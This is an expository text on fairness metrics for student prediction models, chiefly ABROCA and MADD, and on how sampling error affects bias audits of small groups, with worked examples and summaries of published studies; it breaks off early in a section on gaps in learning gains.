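Equalised odds, predictive parity and demographic parity all judge a model at one threshold, but a college may use the same risk score for several purposes that need different thresholds. It can email anyone with a slight risk of dropping out, because an automated email costs almost nothing, but a weekly tutor is expensive, so only the students with the highest scores get one. The model may also need a fairness check before the college has decided how to use the score. Education researchers have therefore designed two metrics that use the scores directly, without a threshold. ABROCA compares how well a model ranks the students in two groups. MADD, short for Model Absolute Density Distance, compares the scores that the two groups receive.

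### The area between two ROC curves

Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, introduced ABROCA, the Absolute Between-ROC Area. Let $ROC_A(x)$ be the share of group A's future dropouts that the model flags when its threshold wrongly flags a share $x$ of the group's other students. Then

$$ABROCA = \int_0^1 \left| ROC_A(x) - ROC_B(x) \right| \, dx$$

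ABROCA is 0 when the two curves coincide. It cannot exceed 0.5 unless one group's curve falls below the diagonal, where the model does worse than guessing. A value of 0.05 means that the share of future dropouts the model catches differs between the two groups by five percentage points, averaged over all false positive rates.

Subtracting one group's AUC from the other's would be simpler, but this fails when the curves cross. Suppose group A's curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.6) to (1, 1), and group B's from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 1).

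| Other students wrongly flagged | Future dropouts flagged in A | Future dropouts flagged in B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 40% | 70% | 80% |

Both groups have an AUC of 0.70, so the difference is 0. But the model works much better for group A at a strict threshold for tutoring, and better for group B at a loose threshold for emails. The ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of one-third, and the area between them is 0.033 on each side of that point. Subtracting the AUCs cancels these two areas, while ABROCA adds them and gives 0.067.

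ABROCA is never smaller than the difference in AUC, and the two are equal if the curves do not cross. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2025) point out that chance inflates ABROCA in small samples, because random variation in the curves can only add area.

ABROCA gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including those no college would tolerate. Gardner and colleagues suggest narrowing the limits of integration when the likely range of thresholds is known. In the example, limiting the false positive rate to 20% leaves an area of 0.02 over a width of 0.2, an average gap of 10 percentage points, all in group A's favour.

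### Dropout models for 44 online courses

Gardner and colleagues tried the metric on 44 massive open online courses, using five dropout models from two earlier studies. Each model used a student's first three weeks of activity to predict whether the student would last until the final week. The researchers trained the models on earlier runs of each course, with about 3.1 million students in all, and tested them on the latest run, with about 1.1 million. They compared men with women, inferring gender from students' names and leaving out anyone whose name was ambiguous.

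| Model | Information used | Mean ABROCA (95% interval) | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 7 activity counts | 0.035 (0.022–0.048) | 0.653 |
| Logistic regression | 7 activity counts | 0.035 (0.026–0.044) | 0.669 |
| Support vector machine | 7 activity counts | 0.031 (0.023–0.040) | 0.693 |
| Classification tree | About 190 measures, including assignments and forum posts | 0.028 (0.017–0.039) | 0.715 |
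| Naive Bayes | The same 190 or so | 0.018 (0.010–0.025) | 0.558 |

The models that used more information had significantly lower ABROCA. ABROCA was larger in courses where men were a very large majority or made up less than about 45% of students, and this pattern was similar for all five models. Across all pairs of course and model, ABROCA had almost no correlation with AUC (0.029), which Gardner and colleagues take as evidence that fairness need not reduce accuracy.

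Naive Bayes, in the last row of the table, had the lowest ABROCA, but its AUC of 0.558 is barely better than guessing. A model that guesses for everybody has the same diagonal ROC curve for both groups, so its ABROCA is 0. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that adding randomness to a model's predictions can reduce ABROCA to 0 but makes the model perform worse. Low ABROCA therefore counts in a model's favor only if the model also predicts well. The classification tree better supports their conclusion, since it had the highest AUC and the second-lowest ABROCA.

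*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the most accurate of four kinds of neural network for knowledge tracing was also the least fair by ABROCA. The researchers trained the networks on 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions from the Eedi data set. They compared pupils whose records showed eligibility for free school meals or the pupil premium, a common British marker of poverty, with pupils whose records showed neither. The most accurate network had an AUC of 0.807 and an ABROCA of 0.023, while the other three had AUCs of 0.757 to 0.765 and an ABROCA of 0.018. When the researchers removed the part of the best network that learns how difficult each question is, its AUC fell to 0.766 and its ABROCA to 0.018. They also tried to train group differences out of the networks, but this sharply reduced ABROCA only once, for gender in Open University data, where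 ABROCA fell from 0.019 to 0.004 and AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711.

The same study suggests that crossing curves may matter less than the theory implies. For poverty in the Eedi data and gender in the Open University data, ABROCA and the difference in AUC agreed to within 0.001 for every network, so the curves can hardly have crossed. Gardner and colleagues, however, say they often found crossing curves in online courses. An auditor can check whether the curves cross for a particular model by plotting them. The auditor also needs the plot, or the two groups' AUCs, to see which group is worse off, because ABROCA uses the absolute difference between the curves.

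ABROCA does not depend on the threshold for flagging a student, but it does depend on the threshold that defines the label. At the Open University, the official pass mark is 40, and about 96% of submissions reach it. Dang and colleagues therefore counted a submission as successful only if it scored at least 70, then repeated the audit with other cutoffs.

| Mark that counts as success | ABROCA for gender, four networks | Statistically significant? |
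|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.032–0.039 | Yes, for all four |
| 60 | 0.007–0.014 | No, for none |
| 70 | 0.015–0.019 | Yes, for all four |

### More than two groups

ABROCA compares two groups at a time. Gardner and other colleagues later proposed the AUC Gap, in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, for any number of groups, which may overlap:

$$AUC\ Gap = \max_{g,\,g'} \left| AUC_g - AUC_{g'} \right|$$

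This metric is the difference in ranking accuracy between the group whose students the model ranks most accurately and the group whose students it ranks least accurately. The researchers applied it to models that predict whether first-year students at four US universities will enrol again the following autumn. They divided students into four groups by sex and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority. The gap was statistically significant in 20 of the 24 combinations of university and training method they tested. In 17 of the 24, the model ranked women who were not from an underrepresented minority least accurately.

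The gaps tended to be smaller when the researchers looked at sex alone or minority status alone. A model could serve minority men and non-minority women badly and the other two groups well, and neither comparison would show much.

The AUC Gap has the problem that ABROCA solved, because the crossing curves in the example above have a gap of 0. It is also hard to use for small groups. A group has no AUC unless it contains at least one student who left and one who stayed, so the researchers could not examine any other combinations.

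### Comparing the scores that two groups receive

In *Is Your Model "MADD"?* (2023), Verger, Lallé and colleagues proposed MADD, a metric that does not use the label. They were concerned that a model can make similar numbers of errors in two groups while treating them very differently. Computing MADD takes four steps.

1. Divide the range of predicted probabilities, from 0 to 1, into $m$ bins of equal width.
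2. For each group, work out the share of its students whose predicted probability falls in each bin. Call these shares $d_{A,k}$ and $d_{B,k}$ for bin $k$.
3. In each bin, take the absolute difference between the two shares.
4. Add up the differences.

$$MADD = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left| d_{A,k} - d_{B,k} \right|$$

Here is an example with four bins, where the score is the predicted risk of dropping out.

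| Predicted risk | Share of group A | Share of group B | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

MADD is 0 if the two groups have the same share of students in every bin. It reaches its maximum of 2 if no bin contains students from both groups, since each group's shares then add 1 to the total.

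Half of MADD is the largest possible gap between the two groups in the share of students who fall in any chosen set of bins. In the example, a college that flags everyone above 0.5 flags 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points, which is half of the MADD of 0.8. No threshold on the edge of a bin can produce a larger gap in flags, so a low MADD means that the model comes close to demographic parity at every such threshold.

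Verger and colleagues also recommend plotting the two distributions, and they look for two patterns. In "unequal treatment", one group's average score is higher than the other's. In "stereotypical judgement", the model gives many members of one group the same score.

MADD doesn't measure how far apart the groups' scores are. Suppose everyone in group A has a predicted risk of 0.705 and everyone in group B has 0.715. With bins 0.01 wide, the groups fall in different bins, so MADD is 2, the same as if the risks were 0.05 and 0.95. The Wasserstein distance, which Kim and Kim used to compare predictions under counterfactual fairness, would distinguish these cases because it measures how far the scores would have to move for the two distributions to match.

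### Choosing the width of the bins

MADD depends on the width of its bins, called the bandwidth. With a single bin, MADD is always 0. With extremely narrow bins, almost every student is alone in a bin, so MADD approaches 2 even if the groups are alike.

In the first paper Verger and colleagues set the width at 0.01 by judgement. The group's follow-up, *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness with the MADD Metric*, treats the bins as an estimate of two smooth underlying distributions. It proves that the estimate is most accurate when the width is of the order of

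$$c = \left( \frac{\sqrt{n_A} + \sqrt{n_B}}{\sqrt{n_A\, n_B}} \right)^{2/3}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the groups. For two groups of 10,000 students, $c$ is 0.074.

The theorem gives only an order of magnitude, so the researchers wrote a search procedure. It calculates MADD for hundreds of widths and picks the range over which MADD changes least. On simulated scores for two groups of 10,000, it chose widths from 0.007 to 0.040. The average MADD over that range was 1.19, which matched the true distance. In further simulations, the typical error was 0.08 with about 400 students in total and 0.028 with about 3,000.

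When the researchers repeated their Open University analysis with the new procedure, 13 of the 24 results stayed the same and the others changed only slightly, so the original choice of 0.01 had not distorted their findings. However, a stable result can still be partly due to chance when a group is small, and only about 140 of the 1,590 students in one test set had declared a disability.

### What MADD found at the Open University

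Verger and colleagues used records from two Open University courses, one in social sciences (7,903 students) and one in science and technology (7,758). They removed students who had withdrawn and predicted whether the rest would pass with four common models. The models used eight pieces of information, including gender, disability, the deprivation level of the student's home area, and the number of clicks on course materials. The figures below are for the social sciences course.

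| Model | MADD: gender | MADD: poverty | MADD: disability | ABROCA: gender | ABROCA: poverty | ABROCA: disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.72 | 1.85 | 1.57 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Decision tree | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.37 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Logistic regression looks best or nearly best by ABROCA and worst by MADD. For poverty, it has the same ABROCA as the decision tree (0.03) but more than twice the MADD (1.85). It ranked students about equally well within each group but gave the two groups almost entirely different scores. MADD doesn't measure the distance between scores, so those scores could be far apart or consistently a little apart.

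Surprisingly, the plots show that three of the four models gave lower chances of passing to the group that Verger and colleagues label less deprived. In the English deprivation index, a low band normally means a more deprived area, so the two labels may be swapped. MADD would be the same either way, because it treats the groups symmetrically.

Verger and colleagues conclude that similar predictive performance across groups does not guarantee similar treatment, and that a school should look at both metrics. They favour the decision tree, which had an accuracy of up to 93% and fairly low MADD values. Naive Bayes had the lowest MADD for gender, but its accuracy was only 62%, lower than that of a model that predicted a pass for everybody.

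Another study of Open University data shows that the two metrics can disagree about which of two models is less fair. Kim and Kim's model that used disability had a MADD of 0.59 and an ABROCA of 0.10, and they called it highly biased based on both values. Its MADD is about a third as large as that of Verger and colleagues' logistic regression for disability, but its ABROCA is about three times as large. Neither metric has an agreed value above which a model counts as unfair.

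### Correcting a model's scores with MADD

The follow-up study also proposes a way to reduce MADD after a model has made its predictions. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the distributions of scores in the two groups and $f$ the distribution for all students together. The method moves each group's distribution part of the way towards $f$:

$$\tilde{f}_A = (1-\lambda) f_A + \lambda f, \qquad \tilde{f}_B = (1-\lambda) f_B + \lambda f$$

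With $\lambda = 0$ the scores don't change, and with $\lambda = 1$ the two distributions coincide. Each student keeps the same rank within their group. For example, a student at the 30th percentile of group A before the correction receives the score at the 30th percentile of the new distribution.

The correction keeps the order of scores within each group, so each group's ROC curve stays the same, apart from ties. It can reduce MADD almost to zero while leaving ABROCA unchanged. It has the same effect as giving each group its own threshold on the original scores, a practice many people consider unfair in itself.

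The researchers choose $\lambda$ to minimise a weighted average of the error rate and half of MADD, with equal weights in their experiments. On simulated scores, the error rate rose from 36.1% to 39.0% while half of MADD fell from 0.598 to 0.063. For poverty in the social sciences course, the error rate rose from 33.2% to 33.6% while half of MADD fell from 0.431 to 0.158. The second result comes from about 700 students and fluctuated a good deal as $\lambda$ changed.

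The small loss of accuracy is less impressive than it looks. About 70% of students in these data passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been right about 70% of the time, and the model had little accuracy above that to lose. An overall error rate also doesn't show which students the new errors affect. McConvey and colleagues therefore counted missed and wrongly flagged students in each group, but the MADD study does not report such counts.

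### Where each metric goes wrong

Hand-made cases show what each metric cannot detect. All of them use a threshold of 0.5 and groups of 100 students.

Suppose 40 students in group A and 20 in group B would drop out. The model gives group A's future dropouts a risk of 0.9 and its other students 0.6. It gives group B's future dropouts 0.6 and its other students 0.3. The model ranks students perfectly within each group, so the two ROC curves are identical and ABROCA is 0. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model flags everyone in group A, including 60 students who would have stayed, while in group B it flags only the 20 future dropouts. Raising the threshold to 0.75 corrects the flags in group A, but the model then misses every future dropout in group B.

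ABROCA misses this because it compares the two curves at equal false positive rates, which can correspond to different thresholds in each group. Something similar probably happened in the Eedi data. Dang and colleagues found an ABROCA of about 0.02 for poverty, but at a shared threshold of 0.5 the gap was about 0.09 in equalised odds and about 0.11 in demographic parity. The poorer pupils answered 53% of questions correctly and the others 60%, so the model probably gave the poorer pupils lower scores, which would put the shared threshold at a different point on each of two nearly identical curves.

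Dang and colleagues prefer ABROCA partly because the gap in equalised odds was almost the same for all four networks and so could not distinguish them. That is a sensible reason for a researcher choosing between networks, but the nine-point gap is more relevant to a pupil whose software uses a fixed cut-off to decide whether to set more practice. The researchers did not study those decisions, so they do not claim that the gap harmed anyone.

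MADD fails in the opposite way. Suppose that each group has 50 students with a predicted risk of 0.9 and 50 with a predicted risk of 0.1. In each group, 50 students would drop out. In group A, these are exactly the students with high scores. In group B, the model assigns the high scores at random, so it flags 25 future dropouts, misses the other 25 and wrongly flags 25 students who would stay. The two groups have identical score distributions, so MADD is 0. ABROCA is 0.5, the area between a perfect ROC curve and the curve for random guessing.

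Verger and colleagues advise using MADD only on models that predict satisfactorily, but this precaution could fail here. The model predicts correctly for 75% of all students, which might pass as satisfactory, so someone would have to check its accuracy separately for each group.

The remaining case is a model that is right about everybody. At the college where 40 students in group A and 20 in group B would drop out, such a model might give every future dropout a risk near 0.95 and everyone else a risk near 0.05. Its ABROCA is 0, but its MADD is 0.4, because 40% of group A and 20% of group B have a high score. The model is therefore unfair by MADD's standard, even though every flag is correct.

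Applying the correction with $\lambda = 1$ would raise the error rate from 0 to 10%. Of the 200 students, 60 (30%) have a high score, so each group would end up with 30 high scores. Ten future dropouts in group A would lose their flags, and ten students in group B who would not drop out would be flagged.

| Case | ABROCA | MADD | Flags at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group's scores shifted upward | 0 | 1.6 | All of A flagged; the right 20 flagged in B |
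| Same scores, accurate for A and random for B | 0.5 | 0 | All right in A; half wrong in B |
| Perfect model, more need in A | 0 | 0.4 | All right in both |

The follow-up study accepts the last objection and recommends that auditors use a metric from the same family as equalised odds when a difference between the groups' scores is acceptable.

Using both metrics together, as Verger and colleagues recommend, is better than using either alone, but it does not solve the problem. In both the first and last cases, ABROCA is 0 and MADD is well above 0, yet one model would flag 60 students who do not need help and the other makes no mistakes. The error rates at the threshold distinguish the two models, provided that the labels are sound.

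### What is educational about them

Gardner and colleagues give two main reasons why ABROCA suits education. First, the same prediction may lead to many kinds of help, at thresholds that are unknown when the model is tested. Second, a prediction that a student will drop out is neither good nor bad in itself. Verger and colleagues justify MADD by pointing to hidden historical biases in educational records.

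All of these reasons apply outside education. A hospital can use one risk score both to send reminders and to assign a nurse, and police and court records have hidden biases too. The formulas are not specific to students either, since ABROCA needs only scores, labels and groups, and MADD needs only scores and groups. *FairTabGen* (2025), a method for generating artificial health records, uses ABROCA as one of three parts of a fairness score. Statisticians have long used MADD's sum of absolute differences to compare two distributions, and Verger and colleagues count it as a strength that their approach works on tabular data from any field.

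ABROCA and MADD, both developed in education, allow for things an auditor may not know. ABROCA does not assume a single threshold or a single favourable outcome, and MADD does not assume that the label is right. Neither measures what happens to students after the model flags them, or whether the help works.

ABROCA is most useful early on, when a college is comparing models and has not decided how it will use the scores. Once the college has set its tutoring budget, it knows roughly how many students it can flag. McConvey and colleagues observe that advisers see caseloads and never the fairness metrics. A caseload comes from one threshold, so the college then learns more from the numbers of students missed and wrongly flagged at that threshold than from an average over thresholds it will never use.

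## How much of a measured gap between groups is chance

When a college checks how often a model misses future dropouts in each group, some groups may have very few of them. Suppose the model misses 25% of future dropouts in every group, and the college has 400 in its largest group and 8 in a small one. In the large group, the measured share will nearly always fall between 21% and 29%. In the small group, the model will miss at least four in about 11% of cohorts and none in about 10%. An auditor who looks at a single cohort could conclude that the model misses students in the small group twice as often as others, or never misses them, although its underlying miss rate is the same for every group.

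### Sampling error, intervals and power

Sampling error is the difference between a rate measured in one sample and the model's long-run rate. Its typical size is the standard error,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the long-run rate and $n$ the number of students used to calculate it. For the share of students missed, $n$ is the number of future dropouts, which is much smaller than the group. In the example, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for the large group and 15 for the small one. Halving it takes four times as many students.

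A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true gap, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If the model misses 4 of the 8 and 100 of the 400, the measured gap is 25 points and the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 54, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a gap of 50 points.

The p-value is the probability that a model with no true gap would produce a gap at least as large as the one measured. Researchers call a gap statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. Power is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose a model misses 25% of future dropouts in one group and 35% in another. A college needs about 325 future dropouts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If a fifth of students drop out, that means about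 1,600 students per group. With much less data, an audit will often find no significant gap even when the model is unfair.

### Simulations in which the true gap is zero

In *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) measured how large a gap chance alone can produce. They simulated models that perform equally well for a small group and for everyone else, so any gap they measured was sampling error. They varied the size of the small group (from 10 to 400 students out of 1,000, and from 10 to 4,000 out of 10,000), the share of students with the outcome, the model's error rate and the metric. They ran each combination 100 times and reported the middle 90% of the gaps.

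For error rates, the simulation generated true outcomes and then made each prediction wrong with the same probability in both groups. When the small group had 10 of the 1,000 students, 30% of students had the outcome and the error rate was 10%, the gap in false positive rates ranged from −0.115 to 0.188. The small group had only seven students without the outcome, so its false positive rate could be 0, 14%, 29% and so on, but never 10%. The ends of the range correspond to zero and two false positives among those seven.

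For AUC, they drew scores for students with and without the outcome from two overlapping normal curves, with the same two curves for both groups. These are their results for a group of 10 students among 1,000.

| True AUC, both groups | Share with the outcome, group of 10 | Share with the outcome, others | Middle 90% of AUC gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | −0.561 to 0.404 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 40% | −0.232 to 0.286 |
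| 0.6 | 10% | 40% | −0.601 to 0.416 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 10% | −0.388 to 0.275 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10% | −0.339 to 0.121 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 40% | −0.554 to 0.111 |

If only one student in a group of ten has the outcome, the group's AUC depends on where the model ranks that student among the other nine. If the true AUC is 0.9, the measured AUC can be at most 0.1 above it but can fall much further below. Chance will therefore sometimes make a good model look badly biased against a small group, but can hardly make it look biased in the group's favour.

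In simulations by Choi and colleagues, every metric they tried varied more in smaller groups. Higher error made the AUC gaps more variable but had no consistent effect on gaps in false positive or false negative rates. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations leave out one real source of unfairness, which is that a model trained on few students from a group may predict less accurately for them. A small group is therefore more likely to have a real gap, and that gap is harder to measure.

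### Intervals for real dropout predictions

Choi and colleagues used the records of 3,630 university students who had either graduated or dropped out. They trained a simple model on 70% of the students, using seven facts about each, such as admission grade and parents' occupations, and tested it on the rest. They coded graduation as positive, so their false positive rate is the share of dropouts the model predicted would graduate. That rate was 67.9% for women and 61.6% for men, and the AUC was 0.722 for women and 0.690 for men.

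They used Newcombe's method, which works only for proportions, for the gap in students missed. It calculates an interval for each group's rate and then combines the two into an interval for the difference. The gap was 6.3 points, with an interval from −2.8 to 15.3. AUC is not a proportion, so they used bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new sample of students at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the gap each time. The spread of the 10,000 results gives the interval, which ran from −0.004 to 0.069 for the AUC gap of 0.032.

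Both intervals include zero, so chance could explain both gaps. The first also includes a miss rate 15 percentage points higher for women than for men. The second is probably too narrow, because each resample contained 3,630 students, the size of the whole data set, while the test set had only about 1,090. With 1,090 students, a standard formula for AUC gives an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.10.

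The paper makes four recommendations:

1. Use groups that are large enough.
2. Report confidence intervals instead of relying on single figures or p-values, because readers easily mistake a non-significant result for proof of fairness.
3. Use at least two metrics, since they react differently to error rates and rare outcomes.
4. Estimate how biased a model is instead of declaring bias present or absent, since no useful educational model is entirely free of it.

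To illustrate the first, Choi and colleagues cite *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024), an audit with data on 831 white students, 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students and 4 Native American students. Zambrano and colleagues concluded that performance was close to equal across all groups and that the models could be used fairly for diverse students at scale. The largest AUC difference between intersectional groups was 0.033. According to Choi and colleagues, the audit left out groups of fewer than 10, so its conclusion cannot cover the four Native American students. The gaps were probably so small because each student answers many questions in tutoring software. But a student's answers tend to resemble one another, so a hundred answers from each of four students provide little evidence of how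 well the model would work for a fifth.

### When bootstrapping fails

Choi and colleagues suggest bootstrapping when a researcher cannot collect more data, but this is poor advice for very small groups. Suppose a group has four future dropouts and the model catches all of them. Every resample of those four also shows no missed students, so the bootstrap interval for the group's miss rate runs from 0% to 0%. The interval that Newcombe's method uses for each group runs from 0% to 49% in this case.

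*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses US census data to compare how often a model predicted a high income for a small group and for everybody else. For a group of two people, the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from −0.204 to −0.192, which looks like precise evidence of discrimination. For small groups, the paper recommends a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior, a range of values considered plausible in advance, and updates it with the data. For the same two people, this method's interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488 with a neutral prior, but from −0.236 to 0.037 with a prior based on the training data. The result for such a small group therefore depends heavily on the prior. For a group of 210, the two methods agreed to within half a percentage point.

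Ferrara and colleagues also calculated when a group is too small to show a statistically significant difference. If a model gives 30% of all students an unfavourable prediction, at least six people in a group of 10 must receive one for the difference to be significant. If it gives 90% of all students an unfavourable prediction, a group needs at least 35 members, even if every member receives one. By the same arithmetic, if a college flags 10% of its students for tutoring, a group with no flagged members must have at least 35 students before the college has significant evidence that the model flags that group less often.

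### Why ABROCA is worse affected

Chance can make an ordinary gap positive or negative, so over many audits of a fair model the errors average out to about zero. ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, is never negative, so its errors cannot cancel out, and chance gives even a fair model a positive ABROCA on average.

Borchers and Baker simulated a model with a true AUC of 0.8 for each of two equally sized groups, in which half of the students had the outcome. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 students, the lower end of the 95% range was 0.03, so almost every fair model appeared to have some bias. The distribution also had a long upper tail. Chance values were even higher when the groups differed in size or the outcome was rare.

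ABROCA is most useful when two groups have similar AUCs but their ROC curves cross. Measured curves are also most likely to cross by chance when the AUCs are similar, so ABROCA is least reliable in these cases.

This casts doubt on the ABROCA values of 0.03 to 0.06 that Verger and colleagues reported for disability at the Open University. One of their test sets compared about 140 students with 1,450 others, which is about as precise as comparing two groups of 255. Chance alone would give an ABROCA of about 0.04 for groups of those sizes. MADD also adds up absolute differences, so chance inflates it too. With 100 bins, MADD would be about 0.7 by chance if the two groups had identical distributions spread evenly over the whole range. This figure is lower when scores bunch together, as real scores usually do, or when the bins are wider.

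Sampling error also inflates measures that take the largest gap among many groups, as Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. Suppose a model has the same true AUC for every group, and each group's measured AUC has a standard error of 0.02. The expected gap between the highest and lowest measured AUC is about 0.023 with two groups and about 0.065 with 12. Bootstrapping does not remove this inflation, because each resample adds sampling error to the error already in the data. Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part due to sampling, including the part that the bootstrap adds. On census data, the uncorrected measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

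### A significance test for ABROCA

An auditor needs to know how large an ABROCA could arise by chance in the data at hand. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, found that chance values do not follow any of the standard distributions he tried, so ordinary tests are unsuitable. He proposed a randomisation test instead. The test repeatedly shuffles the group labels among the students, which breaks any link between group and performance, and recalculates ABROCA each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher ABROCA than the real labels do.

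The test needs a lot of data. With equally sized groups and a balanced outcome, it needed about 1,000 students in the test set to reach 80% power for a true AUC difference of 0.1. A difference of 0.05 often needed well over 2,000. When one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, power remained low for a difference of 0.1 even with 2,000 students. Developers usually keep only a fifth of their data for testing, so a test set of 2,000 students requires 10,000 records. Borchers notes that test sets in higher education research rarely exceed 2,000 and suggests combining data from several sites.

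Dang and colleagues audited four knowledge tracing networks on the Eedi data set. On the full data, three of the networks had an ABROCA of 0.018 for poverty, and none of 200 random shuffles produced one as high. When they examined the fourth and most accurate network on one mathematical skill at a time, with far fewer answers for each, shuffling alone gave a median ABROCA of 0.018. The same value was therefore strong evidence of a gap in the full data but about what chance alone would produce for a typical skill, so no fixed value of ABROCA can serve as a limit for every audit.

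The median ABROCA across the 195 skills in the real data was 0.029, and the gap was statistically significant for 39 skills. The largest ABROCA for any skill was 0.122, more than five times the overall figure. The count of 39 is an upper limit because the researchers shuffled individual answers in this analysis, which ignores the similarity between answers from the same student.

An audit that runs many tests will find some gaps by chance. Dang and colleagues ran 44 tests in their main audit, and at the usual 5% level about two would be significant even if every network were fair. After they corrected for this, the age gaps in the Open University data were no longer significant for any network. They also found that a bootstrap interval for ABROCA can lie almost entirely above the measured value, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of bias.

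### Groups too small to audit

When colleges examine combinations of characteristics, such as race, gender and disability, the number of students in each group shrinks quickly. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate that three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 2,592 groups, which is more than the number of students at many colleges.

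Auditors often exclude groups below a minimum size, which makes the figures more reliable but leaves those students unaudited. Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise already marginalised groups. Another approach is to multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. If the tolerance is 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of students and still pass.

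Merging small groups narrows the interval but can hide a gap between them. Suppose a model catches 18 of 20 future dropouts in one small group and 10 of 20 in another. Together that is 28 of 40, or 70%. If the model also catches 70% of those in all other groups, the merged audit shows no gap, although the model misses half of the future dropouts in the second group. Averaging over skills can also hide bias. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, the model was equally accurate across reading levels on average but biased on particular skills.

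Collecting more data raises privacy concerns. Choi and colleagues warn that it can mean more surveillance of communities that have good reasons to distrust institutions, and some laws restrict the collection of demographic data. There may also be no more data to collect. A college with four Native American students may already have records on all of them, in which case it can only combine several years or borrow data from other colleges. Both methods assume that the model treats the added students as it treats the college's own, which may be false if the student body or the curriculum differs.

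### What a school can conclude

Before looking at the results, a school should decide how large a gap it would tolerate. Borchers does not propose a general figure, because the right one depends on the consequences of the decision. Suppose a college accepts a gap of up to 10 percentage points in the share of students missed. The fourth row uses the gap between women and men that Choi and colleagues found, the fifth uses the small group of eight, and the other rows use invented numbers.

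| Measured gap | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −3 to 7 | Any gap is probably tolerable |
| 6 points | 3 to 9 | A real gap, but within the limit |
| 18 points | 12 to 24 | Probably an unacceptable gap |
| 6 points | −3 to 15 | Undecided |
| 25 points | −4 to 54 | Undecided |

A yes-or-no verdict would hide the difference between the first row and the last two, and it can also be unstable. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated audits of models while changing only how the computer carried out the arithmetic. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose intervals contained the pass mark, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

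When the result is inconclusive, someone still has to choose whether to use the model. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two rules for this choice. Both set a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equal performance. The "optimist" accepts a model unless the data show that it falls below the standard for some group. The "pessimist" accepts it only if the data show that it meets the standard for all of them. Suppose the standard is to catch 70% of future dropouts, and the model catches six of nine in a small group. Their formula gives a range of 41% to 92%, so the optimist would accept the model and the pessimist would reject it.

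The pessimist's rule seems right when a flag bars a student from a course, because the student is the one harmed by the college's uncertainty. But it would rule out almost every model for the smallest groups. A model that truly catches only 70% of future dropouts would still catch four out of four 24% of the time, so even a perfect record on four students cannot show that a model meets the standard. The optimist's rule is easier to defend when a flag leads only to an offer of optional tutoring, but it can reward a college for keeping too little data to find a problem.

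Sampling error limits what a college can infer about the model's future behaviour, but it doesn't cast doubt on what happened this year. If the model missed four of the eight students in a small group who later dropped out, those four went without help, and a confidence interval for the gap that includes zero is no reason to ignore them. With so few students, staff can read each record and look for a cause, such as missing grades from a previous school. They can then correct it for the next cohort without waiting for a statistically significant gap.

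## Fairness in what students learn

Error rates measure the accuracy of a model's predictions, not what happens to the students. Suppose a maths program correctly predicts that pupils who read English poorly will fail its next word problem, then gives them another like it. These pupils learn less maths than everyone else, even though the program's predictions are just as accurate for them.

A loan is a fixed good, but two groups can receive the same lessons and learn different amounts. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the groups' learning gains, meaning how much more students know after using a system than they did before, or than they would have known without it.

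### Widening, constant and closing gaps

Kizilcec and Lee describe three possible outcomes when a school introduces something that helps both an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. The table illustrates them with invented average test scores.

| Pattern | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening gap | 40 to 45 | 70 to 80 | 30 | 35 |
| Constant gap | 40 to 50 | 70 to 80 | 30 | 30 |
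| Closing gap | 40 to 55 | 70 to 80 | 30 | 25 |

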